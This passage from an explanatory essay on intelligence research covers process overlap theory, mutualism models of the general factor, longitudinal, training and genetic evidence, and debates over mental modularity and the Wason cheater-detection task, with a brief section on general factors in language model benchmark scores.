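Excellent verbal ability raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points for someone with strong executive processes but by only 5 for someone with weak ones, whose chance cannot exceed 12 per cent however good their verbal ability. Weak executive processes are therefore a bottleneck that lowers scores on verbal, spatial and reasoning tests alike, which makes the scores correlate. People with strong executive processes differ mainly in their specific abilities, so their scores should correlate less. This matches the weaker correlations among people of high ability, which Spearman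 had tried to explain with his steam engine analogy.

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* simulated 1,000 people to check that the theory could produce *g*. Each person had 200 mental processes, of which 50 were executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 specific to fluid reasoning. All 200 were independent, so being good at one did not predict being good at another. The simulated people took nine tests of 100 items. An average verbal or spatial item used 6 executive processes and 14 from its own domain, and an average reasoning item used 14 executive processes and 6 specific to fluid reasoning.

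The researchers then fitted the standard hierarchical model, with *g* above three broad abilities, and the fit was almost perfect. Over 200 runs, the comparative fit index averaged 1.00 (above 0.95 is good) and the error index averaged 0.01 (below 0.08 is acceptable). Fluid reasoning had the highest loading on *g*, as it does in real data, because its items used the most executive processes. Simulated tests of three kinds of executive process together accounted for 48 per cent of the variance in *g*.

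So a good fit for a model with *g* on top is no evidence that a general ability produced the data. Whether this simulation lacked a general ability is more debatable. No process was in every item, but with 100 items per test, each executive process appeared in about 12 items of every verbal and spatial test and 28 of every reasoning test. All nine tests therefore partly measured a person's overall level on the 50 executive processes. A defender of *g* could say that this overall level is what they mean by *g*. Kovacs and Conway could answer that it is only a total, like the total of Thomson's elements, and that damage to one of the 50 processes would not affect the other 49.

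The answer would be more convincing if we knew what the processes were. The researchers who proposed the theory concede that they treated the executive system as "a black box". Psychologists disagree about how many executive processes there are, how to measure them, and even whether control of attention is one ability or several.

### Abilities that help each other grow

In sampling theories, tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of abilities, so tests that each measured a single ability would not correlate. In mutualism, even these pure tests would correlate, because the abilities themselves become correlated as a child develops.

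Van der Maas and colleagues took the idea from ecology. Some lakes have better water, more plants and more kinds of animals than others, and measurements of many lakes might well yield a general factor. That factor wouldn't need a single cause, because the living things in a lake can help one another to thrive. Mental abilities may also help one another to develop. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which let her use her memory more efficiently. Children also use grammar to work out what new words mean, and the meanings of words to work out grammar.

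The growth of each ability follows this equation:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

The left side is the speed at which ability *i* is growing, and *x*ᵢ is its current level. The first term on the right describes how the ability would grow by itself. Growth speeds up at first, at a rate set by *a*ᵢ, then slows as the level approaches a ceiling, *K*ᵢ. Van der Maas and colleagues interpret the ceiling as a limited resource, such as the size of the neural system supporting the ability. The second term adds the boost from the other abilities. *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* boosts ability *i*, and Σ means we add up these contributions. People differ in *K*, but in the basic model *M* is the same for everyone.

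Growth stops when the right side equals zero. Dividing it by *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ then leaves *K*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ = 0, or

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

The adult level of each ability is the limit it would reach alone plus the increase produced by the other abilities. It does not depend on starting levels or growth rates.

With two abilities that help each other with equal strength *m*, the final levels are *x*₁ = *K*₁ + *mx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *mx*₁. Substituting one equation into the other gives

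*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *mK*₂)/(1 − *m*²) and *x*₂ = (*K*₂ + *mK*₁)/(1 − *m*²)

The level of each ability now depends on both resources. If *m* is 0.3, two extra units of verbal resource raise a person's verbal ability by 2.2 units and her reasoning by 0.66.

To find the correlation, let the two resources be independent across people and have the same variance, *v*. Then each ability has a variance of *v*(1 + *m*²)/(1 − *m*²)², and their covariance, the part of the variation that they share, is 2*mv*/(1 − *m*²)². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

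*r* = 2*m*/(1 + *m*²)

At *m* = 0.3 this is 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55, although the resources themselves do not correlate at all.

With more abilities, much weaker links are enough. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, independent resources and links of only 0.05. Two abilities linked that weakly would correlate at 0.10, but the correlations among the 16 were close to 0.5 because the other 15 abilities helped each one both directly and indirectly. One factor fitted the data well. The results looked almost the same when the researchers instead set the links to zero and gave people correlated resources, which is a version of the single-cause view.

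They also reproduced the hierarchy of abilities. When links were 0.08 within each of four groups of abilities and 0.02 between groups, the scores yielded four group factors with *g* above them. The positive manifold remained even when about a fifth of the links were negative, as might happen if time spent on chess leaves less time for French.

One weakness of the simple model is that its results depend heavily on the exact strength of the links. According to the steady-state equation, 16 abilities would correlate at only 0.14 if every link were 0.03, but at 0.87 if every link were 0.06. From about 0.067 upwards, the abilities would grow without limit. At 0.05, the value used in the simulation, the average ability ends at four times the level it would reach alone, so three-quarters of it comes from other abilities. Small random disturbances can prevent the unlimited growth, and real links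 presumably vary in strength. Still, the researchers chose 0.05 to show that mutualism could work, and did not estimate it from data on children.

### What the models prove

The simulations produce a general factor without any single underlying capacity, so a general factor does not establish psychological *g*, however large the factor is and however many countries it appears in. Better factor analysis would not change this, because a mutualism model with equal links and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary likewise call Thomson's and Spearman's models "statistically indistinguishable", although the two models assume radically different pictures of the brain.

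None of this disproves psychological *g*. Even Shalizi, who calls *g* a myth in his title, grants that the statistical argument alone gives no reason to doubt that *g* is real. His doubts come from neuroscience and cognitive psychology. The long failure to identify a single cause gives the alternatives some support, as van der Maas and colleagues argue. But the alternatives have a similar problem. Thomson never said what a bond was, how the executive processes work is still unknown, and the strengths of the links in the mutualism model are invented.

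The explanations are also compatible with each other. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues allowed that a single cause, sampling and mutualism might all play a part, and proposed a model that combines them. Mutualism could even amplify a weak common cause. If good health in childhood made the resources for two abilities correlate at 0.2, links of 0.3 between the abilities would raise their correlation to 0.68. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need other kinds of evidence, such as whether gains in one ability lead to later gains in another.

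Computer programs can have a general factor too. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. The correlations were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have learned in training. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that such correlations could arise simply because developers train their models on much of the same text and because newer models tend to be better at everything. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of his main tests. Among those 19,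 the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, and for 77 per cent after he removed the trend over time. Steady improvement therefore explains part of the general factor in his data but not most of it. Shared training text, which this adjustment does not remove, could account for much of the rest. The "fall" in his title is much less certain, because the lowest figure, 64 per cent of the variance, comes from only four models.

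## Which findings tell the explanations of the general factor apart?

All four explanations can account for the same correlations, but they differ on what happens when abilities change. If a girl's vocabulary improves, mutualism implies that her reasoning should benefit, while the single-cause view implies that it should benefit only if the underlying capacity has grown too. Researchers have therefore studied how abilities develop and what happens when someone tries to improve one of them. They have also looked for mental processes and genes that underlie performance across the tests.

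### Does the general factor strengthen with age?

If mutualism is right, *g* should be weak in toddlers and strengthen during childhood. The single-cause view gives no reason to expect it to strengthen much, since the same capacity is at work at every age. Sampling theories make no firm prediction, because the overlap between tests could grow or shrink as children find new ways of doing them.

Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, estimated the strength of *g* in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. His main measure was the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from *g*. It rose only slightly between ages 2.5 and about 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took. Extra tests raise this measure even if *g* stays the same. In the earlier four-test example it is 0.75, and with twelve tests of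 the same quality it would be 0.90. Gignac concluded that his data failed to confirm mutualism, though he stressed the limitations of the analysis. One difficulty is that a child's abilities have already had time to affect each other by age 2.5.

Breit, Brunner and colleagues analysed the scores of 4,129 people on the German Wechsler tests in *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025). According to Petrova's *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (2026), they found that *g* weakened from early childhood to the first years of school, strengthened from about age eight into early adulthood, and weakened again from the thirties until about sixty. The rise after eight fits mutualism, but the earlier fall does not, because under mutualism young children's fast-growing abilities should become more alike. A single cause that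 works the same way at every age does not explain these reversals either.

Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, find no clear evidence that *g* either strengthens or weakens with age, and they consider mutualism consistent with both patterns. On this view, Gignac's result doesn't count against mutualism, but age trends can do little to support it.

### Do vocabulary and reasoning speed each other's growth?

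A more direct test is to follow the same people over time. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a reasoning test in which they completed patterns of shapes. They retested 566 of them about a year and a half later, and modelled the change in reasoning as

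change in reasoning = *β* × earlier reasoning + *γ* × earlier vocabulary

with a matching equation for vocabulary. *β* is usually negative, because people who score high the first time tend to gain less. *γ* is the coupling, the extra gain in one ability that goes with a higher starting level in the other. On the single-cause view there is no direct coupling. Cattell's investment theory implies coupling in one direction, from reasoning to vocabulary, and mutualism implies it in both.

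Kievit and colleagues found coupling in both directions. The standardised coupling was 0.20 from vocabulary to gains in reasoning and 0.14 from reasoning to gains in vocabulary. These effects are modest, accounting for about 4 and 2 per cent of the differences in how much people gained. The mutualism model still fitted far better than the other two models, and by one calculation it was 20 million times more likely to be the best of the three.

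That figure depends heavily on how age enters the *g* model. In the original version, age could affect the scores only through *g*. When Kievit and colleagues let age also affect the test scores directly, the *g* model's disadvantage fell from 29 points to 7 on an index of fit that penalises complexity. A 7-point difference still favours mutualism, but at odds of roughly 35 to 1 rather than 20 million to 1.

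The coupling itself could also appear without vocabulary improving reasoning. Suppose two people get the same reasoning score, but one of them has a much larger vocabulary. On the single-cause view, her vocabulary is a sign that she has more *g* and was unlucky on the reasoning test. She will probably do better next time, and it will look as though her vocabulary has improved her reasoning. This effect can be large. If the two tests correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.8 with itself on retesting, the equation will give a coupling of 0.21 even if nobody's abilities have changed. The comparison with the *g* model is therefore better evidence than the size of the coupling.

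Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the analysis with 227 children tested at about six, seven and eight years old. They also corrected for measurement error, which made almost no difference to the results. Their correction used the consistency of answers within a test, so it would miss the effect of a child having a bad day. As the 2017 paper had predicted, coupling from vocabulary to reasoning was stronger in these younger children, at 0.33 and 0.45. Coupling in the other direction was 0.22 and 0.28, which was not clearly higher than in the older group. They also generated 1,000 artificial data sets from a *g* model, and their method selected that model in 999 of them. So the method is not simply biased towards mutualism, at least if the *g* model they simulated is a fair one.

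Other samples give similar results. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* reports couplings of 0.13 to 0.28 in children followed from age 7 to 13, including some with language disorder. Hofman (2024), in *A comparison of latent variable (g-Factor) and mutualistic network models*, used records from an online maths programme, with about 12,000 children in each of two comparisons. Counting and addition helped each other, as did multiplication and division. This is unsurprising because the skills in each pair are so closely related, so the vocabulary studies are the more important test.

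Kievit and colleagues suggest that vocabulary helps reasoning grow because words help people break a puzzle into steps and remember them. Alternatively, teachers might notice a child's large vocabulary and give her harder work, which then improves her reasoning. Both would be forms of mutualism. But the study was observational, so something else, such as a stimulating home, could have given some children both a large vocabulary and faster growth in reasoning.

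### Does raising one ability raise others?

Interventions avoid some of this uncertainty. If an intervention raises a single general capacity, all test scores should rise in proportion to their loadings on *g*. In mutualism, a lasting improvement in one ability should spread to the others. In the simulation with 16 abilities and links of 0.05, increasing one ability's resource enough to raise that ability by six points would raise each of the other 15 by one point. In sampling theories, only the tests that use the improved elements should benefit.

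Schooling is the largest intervention available. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway lengthened compulsory schooling from seven to nine years, and the timing varied between areas more or less at random. A study of more than 100,000 Norwegian men, described in Ritchie, Bates and Deary's *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), found that each extra year added an average of 3.7 IQ points. A later meta-analysis by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, *How much does education improve intelligence*, combined 42 data sets with over 600,000 people and estimated the gain at 1 to 5 points a year. The gains appeared in every broad kind of ability the studies had measured. This could mean that schooling raises *g* or that schools teach many different things.

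Ritchie, Bates and Deary tested whether schooling affects *g*, performance on particular tests, or both. They studied 1,091 Scots who took ten varied tests at about age 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test in 1947, at age 11. Once the researchers allowed for the score at 11, the model that fitted best was one in which years of schooling affected only particular tests. Schooling was linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to recalling stories (0.15). The other three all measured working memory.

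This evidence is only suggestive. The three models were nearly indistinguishable by the usual measures of fit, and in one reanalysis the third was only marginally better than the second. The participants had also left school half a century earlier, so an early effect on *g* could have faded. Still, the result agrees with other work that Ritchie and colleagues cite. Among the same Scots, schooling was not linked to reaction time or inspection time. In a separate study of schoolchildren, better schools raised scores in mathematics and English but not in processing speed, working memory or reasoning.

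Working memory is closely tied to reasoning, so training it should be a better way to raise a general capacity. Participants typically spend weeks practising tasks such as remembering a sequence while doing something else. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme, which found that people improve on the trained tasks and closely related ones, but not on more distant skills such as reasoning and arithmetic. Ritchie and colleagues also cite a 2014 meta-analysis of older adults as a possible exception.

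Narrow transfer is a problem for the view that *g* is a single capacity that training raises, because reasoning scores should then rise too. The view that *g* is real but hard to change is unaffected, since we can't infer from training that leaves *g* unchanged whether *g* exists. Narrow transfer is also a problem for strong mutualism, on which a better working memory ought to help other abilities grow. Defenders of mutualism can reply that the links between abilities work slowly or mainly in childhood, or that participants learn tricks for the task rather than improving their memory. Mutualism's equations also imply that a boost will fade unless it enlarges the resource behind the ability. These replies are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if there were a kind of training whose benefits did spread.

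Process overlap theory faces the same difficulty. A stronger executive process should raise scores on tests of every kind, especially among people whose scores it had been limiting. So either the training does not strengthen executive processes, or these processes matter less than Kovacs and Conway believe.

### Is control of attention the common element?

If mental tests correlate because they all draw on executive processes, a good measure of those processes should account for most of the correlation. For a long time psychologists had no such measure. In one standard task, people report which way a central arrow points while ignoring the arrows on either side. Researchers then subtract each person's response time when all the arrows agree from their time when the arrows conflict. Both times are reliable, but they correlate so strongly that the subtraction removes most of the real differences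 between people and leaves the measurement error. If each time has a reliability of 0.90 and the two correlate at 0.80, which are typical figures, the reliability of the difference is only 0.50.

In *Attention control and process overlap theory*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2022) used tasks that avoid this subtraction. In one, the time allowed for each answer shrinks as a person succeeds, and the score is the shortest deadline they can meet. They analysed data from 399 adults aged 18 to 35 who had also taken tests of working memory, fluid intelligence and the ability to tell sounds apart. Attention control loaded 0.98 on *g*, while the other three abilities loaded between 0.72 and 0.81.

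They then replaced *g* with attention control and checked which correlations remained.

| Correlation between | Before | After allowing for attention control |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence and telling sounds apart | 0.58 | −0.13 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Fluid intelligence and working memory | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Working memory and telling sounds apart | 0.38 | −0.48 |

The first row is what one would expect if attention links the two abilities. In the second, attention explains much of the link but not all of it. The third is odd because working memory and telling sounds apart should have correlated at about 0.58 if attention were the only link between them, but they correlated at 0.38. Burgoyne and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the negative figure.

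The battery also contained no tests of crystallised intelligence, so these data cannot show whether attention explains why vocabulary correlates with everything else. Even a loading of 0.98 would not favour process overlap theory over a single cause, because someone who believes in psychological *g* could argue that attention control is *g*.

If process overlap theory is right about the bottleneck, scores should correlate less among abler people. In its simplest rivals, the basic single-cause and sampling models in which contributions just add up, the correlations should be equally strong at every level of ability. In *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span*, Tucker-Drob (2009) found weaker correlations at high ability in 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101. Breit and colleagues found the same at all ages in their German data, with the largest effect among young adults.

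This gives process overlap theory only limited support. Spearman reported the pattern in the 1920s, so Kovacs and Conway built their theory to fit a known fact. A single-cause theorist can also explain it by adding Spearman's assumption that extra *g* has diminishing returns. Tests that are too easy could also contribute, since able people would all score near the maximum and their scores would differ too little to correlate strongly.

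### Do the same genes affect every ability?

Twin studies can help show whether the same genes affect different abilities. If one twin's vocabulary predicts the other's spatial ability better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people, some of the same genes probably affect both abilities. Researchers measure this overlap with a genetic correlation, which is 1 if the genetic influences on two abilities are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Trzaskowski, Shakeshaft and Plomin (2013), in *Intelligence indexes generalist genes for cognitive abilities*, report that genetic correlations between diverse verbal and nonverbal tests are above 0.50 in twin studies.

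Those estimates rely on the twin method, which assumes, among other things, that identical twins' upbringings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect test scores. de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, avoided these assumptions by using DNA from unrelated people. Their data came from UK Biobank, a large British health study in which between 11,263 and 331,679 people took each of seven short tests. The genetic correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the correlations between scores. Part of the gap arises because short tests are noisy, which weakens correlations between scores but not genetic correlations.

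A genetic general factor, often called genomic *g*, accounted for 58 per cent of the genetic variance in the seven tests. The share ranged from 95 per cent for a task in which people touch numbers and letters alternately (1, A, 2, B and so on) to 9 per cent for reaction time. The low figure for reaction time counts against the idea that *g* is simply mental speed.

Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, added five tests of reading and language. In this broader set, genomic *g* accounted for 47 per cent of the genetic variance. The other 53 per cent is not all specific to single tests, because it includes genetic effects that the language tests share with each other. The five added tests had an average genetic correlation of 0.84 with each other but only 0.32 with the UK Biobank tests. Some of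 that difference may reflect age, since the language data came from children and young adults and the UK Biobank data from people over 40.

Twin data also suggest that some genetic effects are narrower than *g*. In *Multi-polygenic score prediction of mathematics, reading, and language abilities*, which used 5,000 pairs of twelve-year-olds, genetic differences accounted for 53 per cent of the variance in these three abilities, and for 40 per cent after the researchers removed *g*. *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* identified 76 genes whose activity seems to affect all seven UK Biobank tests, and 62 others that affect individual tests by some route other than *g*.

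It is tempting to conclude from the shared genes that *g* is a single biological capacity. But every explanation of the positive manifold allows for them:

- If there is one underlying capacity, genes that affect it will affect every test.
- In sampling theory, a gene that affects one mental element will affect all the tests that use it. In process overlap theory, the same applies to a gene that affects an executive process.
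- In mutualism, a gene that directly affects only verbal ability will also affect reasoning, because verbal ability helps reasoning grow.

The last case can produce large genetic correlations. In the earlier example of two abilities with links of 0.3, if entirely different genes affect the two underlying resources, the genetic correlation between the adult abilities will still be 0.55. This is about the average that de la Fuente and colleagues observed.

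Studying individual genes could in principle help more to tell the explanations apart. If a stretch of DNA affects the tests only through a single capacity, its effects should be proportional to the tests' loadings on genomic *g*. If it acts on one ability that then influences the others, its effect on that ability should be larger than this pattern predicts. De la Fuente and colleagues linked 30 stretches of DNA to genomic *g*, and only three departed significantly from the proportional pattern. This is only weak evidence for a single cause, because their method picked out stretches that affected many tests, and the effect of each is so small that a modest departure would be hard to detect. They also consider their findings insufficient to determine what causes the positive manifold.

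### Which explanations are still open?

Researchers have also compared the explanations by fitting networks, in which tests are linked directly to each other rather than through a factor. Kan, van der Maas and Levine did this with several data sets in *Extending psychometric network analysis* (2019), and in every case the network fitted better than an established *g* model. But they did not rule out common influences such as shared genes, and a network may fit better only because the particular factor model it is compared with is too simple.

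None of the four explanations has been ruled out, though some extreme versions look unlikely. The coupling studies are evidence against *g* being the only link between abilities, and the narrow effects of training are evidence against mutualism so strong that any improvement spreads widely. Combinations of the explanations are more plausible. Kievit and colleagues, whose 2017 study is the best-known evidence for mutualism, think it most likely that children differ in general ability from early on and that mutualism then amplifies the differences. Those early differences could include differences in executive processes. Researchers could test the amplification directly by teaching extra vocabulary to randomly chosen six-year-olds and following their reasoning for several years.

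## What is a mental module, and is the whole mind made of them?

Sampling theory, process overlap theory and mutualism all assume that the mind has many parts, but they describe those parts in little detail. Philosophers and evolutionary psychologists have tried to describe the parts, which they usually call modules. They disagree about what makes something a module and whether people also reason with modules.

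### Fodor's nine features

In a drawing by the cognitive scientist Roger Shepard, a large monster appears to chase a smaller one down a corridor, but the two are exactly the same size on the page. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, explain that the visual system judges an object's size from the size of its image and its apparent distance. An object twice as far away casts an image half as tall. So if the two monsters' images are equally tall and one monster seems twice as far down the corridor, the visual system treats that monster as twice as tall. People who understand this still see a big monster and a small one.

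Fodor listed nine typical features of a module in 1983, and the drawing illustrates six of them.

| Feature | Meaning | In the monster drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles one narrow kind of input | The system judges size from visual cues |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whether or not we want it to | Nobody can decide to see the monsters as equal |
| Limited central access | Only its results reach consciousness | We see a big monster, not the calculation |
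| Speed | It takes about half a second or less | The difference in size is obvious at a glance |
| Encapsulation | It cannot use what the rest of the mind knows | Measuring the monsters does not help |
| Shallow outputs | It delivers fairly basic descriptions | We see something big and far away |

The other three features concern the brain and childhood, so an illusion cannot demonstrate them. A module has its own brain circuits, it can break down in characteristic ways while other systems keep working, and it develops on a typical schedule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine features to an appreciable degree. Encapsulation mattered most to him, and he expected perception to have evolved it because an animal that sees what it hopes to see, instead of what is there, will not live long.

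Fodor thought that the systems for understanding speech were modular too. English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise, however hard they try. People who repeat speech while listening to it can stay about a quarter of a second behind, or roughly one syllable.

There is evidence against encapsulation even in speech perception. If a cough replaces the first sound of "_eel" in "the _eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel", but if the sentence ends in "orange", they hear "peel". They seem to use the meaning of the sentence to decide what sound they heard. A defender of Fodor could reply that the link between "wheel" and "axle" is stored with the vocabulary, inside the language module, but that reply makes encapsulation harder to test.

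Another challenge comes from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The illusion is strong among Western adults, but hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune to it. This suggests that childhood experience shapes how the visual system judges length. The finding counts more against a fixed inborn module than against encapsulation, because it does not show that an adult can correct the illusion by knowing about it.

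### Why Fodor left reasoning out

Fodor denied that reasoning is modular, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other, and an encapsulated system can draw on only some of them. A juror deciding whether a witness really recognised the defendant might need to know when the moon rose, whether the buses were on strike, and whether the witness owed the defendant money. Nobody could list all the relevant facts in advance. In science, as Fodor put it, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we can find the connection. People also judge an idea by how simple it is and how well it fits with what they already believe, which requires comparing it with their beliefs as a whole.

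The philosopher Peter Carruthers replies that a module may use some information from outside, as long as it cannot use all of it. This looser definition avoids Fodor's conclusion, but Fodor's argument still works against modules as he defined them.

Fodor's "central systems" for reasoning are therefore general-purpose, but that does not make them the same as psychological *g*. His argument is about what information reasoning must be able to use. It gives no reason to think that reasoning depends on a single capacity or that people differ in that capacity.

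### Three arguments for massive modularity

Massive modularity is the view that the mind consists entirely or mostly of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. Its best-known defenders are Carruthers, the anthropologist Dan Sperber, and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who also defends specialised mental systems, dislikes the term "massive modularity". In *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), he says that, as far as he knows, Fodor coined the term as an insult.

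The first argument is based on natural selection, and the encyclopedia credits it to Cosmides and Tooby's *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange* (1992). Our ancestors faced the same problems for many generations, such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators. A system built for one problem solves it faster and more reliably than a general one, so selection should have produced a mind full of specialised systems.

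The philosopher Richard Samuels disputes the second step, arguing that a few general devices with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well. A restaurant can employ a different cook for every dish, or one good cook with a shelf of recipes. Both arrangements use specialised knowledge, but only the first is massively modular, and natural selection could have favoured either.

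The second argument is that a purely general learner would face too many possibilities. Someone with ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion possible plans, far too many to examine. Carruthers argues that mental processes are computations and must be feasible with limited time and energy. He thinks this is possible only if each system can use just some of the mind's knowledge. He concludes that the mind must consist of restricted systems, and so probably of modules.

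Samuels replies that a system must avoid searching all the available information, but it can do this without being denied access to any of it. A reader with a good index can find one fact in a huge library without being locked out of most of the rooms. Even if restricted access were necessary, a system with restricted access would not have to be a module.

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that a completely blank slate would be helpless, but think motives can provide the guidance it lacks. A hungry child tries things that have brought food before, rather than considering every possible action, and she knows she has succeeded when the hunger stops. Evolution could have supplied the hunger and left general-purpose learning to work out how to satisfy it.

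Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* (2010), used computers to support the second argument. They wrote that if general-purpose methods were enough, fast machines that used them should have become intelligent, and they had not. That point is now out of date, because large language models acquire most of their abilities through general-purpose learning, and they write software and prove new theorems. But they learn from far more text than anyone could read, most of it written by people, so their success does not show that a child could become intelligent the same way.

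Carruthers's third argument starts from the claim that complex living things evolve through many small changes. If every part depended on every other, improving one would usually damage the rest. He concludes that complex systems, including the mind, must have parts that natural selection can alter separately.

The philosophers James Woodward and Fiona Cowie object that many biological traits are not separable in this way. Selection could not easily change the number of our lungs without changing other traits, because lungs develop through the same mechanisms that make the body symmetrical. One brain area also seems able to grow only so far unless others grow too. And even if the mind has separable parts, they need not be specialised by subject. Memory and attention, for example, could be separate parts and still be used for every kind of problem.

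None of the three arguments establishes massive modularity, so its defenders need direct evidence of specialised reasoning. Their best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, the card puzzle Kaufman's team used.

### Do people have a module for catching cheats?

The task uses a rule of the form "if P, then Q", and only a case of P without Q breaks it. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and each card shows a customer's drink on one side and age on the other.

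| Card | Need to turn it over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beer (P) | Yes | The drinker may be too young |
| Coke (not P) | No | The rule does not cover Coke |
| 24 years (Q) | No | This customer may drink anything |
| 16 years (not Q) | Yes | This customer may be drinking beer |

The logic is the same when the rule is "every A has a 3 on its back", but people then usually choose the A alone, or the A and the 3. Cosmides and colleagues report that 5 to 30 per cent of people answer correctly when the rule merely describes something, compared with 65 to 80 per cent when breaking the rule amounts to cheating. Familiarity does not explain the gap, because people do badly with a familiar subject, as in "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice", but well with the rules of an imaginary tribe in which only men with a facial tattoo may eat cassava root.

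Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, drew on evolutionary theory to explain such results. Cooperation between unrelated people can evolve only if they can spot those who take the benefits without meeting the requirements. She proposed that the mind has a specialised system for spotting them, which looks for people who took the benefit and people who did not meet the requirement. In the tattoo problem, the cards for these people are also the logically correct choices.

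Looking for cheats can give a different answer from checking whether a rule has been broken. Barrett and Kurzban describe an experiment with the rule that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. Participants tended to look for cheating by the other side. Those who imagined themselves as workers looked for employees who had earned a pension and not received one, which is the correct way to check the rule. Those who imagined themselves as employers looked for employees who had received a pension without earning it, which the rule does not forbid.

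#### Is it only a skill with permissions?

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people have a more general skill with rules about what is permitted. To test this, Cosmides and colleagues invented a tribal law that anyone going out at night must tie a piece of red rock around one ankle, and asked 25 students which cards would show whether anyone had broken it. Eighty per cent chose correctly, compared with 52 per cent of another 25 students when the law applied to staying home, and 44 per cent when it applied to taking out the garbage. All three laws are about what is permitted, but students regard only going out at night as a benefit.

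This is decent evidence that Cheng and Holyoak's explanation isn't enough on its own, though the groups were small. But 52 and 44 per cent are well above the usual scores for descriptive rules, so a general skill with permissions may be part of the explanation.

In another experiment the rule was that only children living in Dover City could attend Dover High, an excellent school. Volunteers had processed the children's papers, and some might have broken the rule. When the volunteers were mothers who might have cheated for their own children, 68 per cent of participants chose the right cards. When they were absent-minded old ladies who might have made mistakes, only 27 per cent did. Cosmides and colleagues conclude that people search for cheats, and do not search equally well for every violation. The result may also have another explanation. A cheating mother would break the rule only to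 get her child into the better school, but a forgetful volunteer could just as easily send a Dover child to the wrong one, so people worried about errors in both directions have a reason to check other cards.

#### Is it only a matter of relevance?

Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, argue that most people choose the cards that seem relevant once they have understood the question, without reasoning about them. If so, a story without any cheating should also make the task easy, provided it draws attention to the right cards.

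They describe a problem in which a prince boasts that everyone of working age in his country has a job. People naturally take him to be denying that anyone is unemployed, so they look for someone of working age and someone without a job. Seventy per cent chose correctly. Only 25 per cent chose correctly when the prince said instead that everyone over 65 is without a job.

They also showed that people do not always look for cheats when a rule allows for cheating. In one problem, the rule was that a tourist who gives an islander a can of tomato sauce receives a bracelet in return. When asked only whether the rule had been respected, none of 30 people chose the two cards that could expose a cheat, and 63 per cent chose the two that could show a completed exchange. When the question also mentioned cheating, 57 per cent of another 30 chose the cheat-exposing cards. Sperber and Girotto point out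 that some earlier studies mentioned cheating in their instructions, so participants may have looked for cheats because they were told to. This criticism does not apply to the red-rock experiment, which asked only about breaking the law.

A swap on the spot leaves little room for cheating, so Sperber and Girotto tried a version in which the tourist takes a bracelet and promises to send a picture from Italy. When the question didn't mention cheating, only 17 per cent chose the cards that would expose it. This is a serious problem for Cosmides, because her system should detect broken promises. Sperber and Girotto also answer evidence like the pension result by arguing that people often understand "if" as working in both directions, so an employer may take the rule to mean that only those who have worked for 15 years get a pension.

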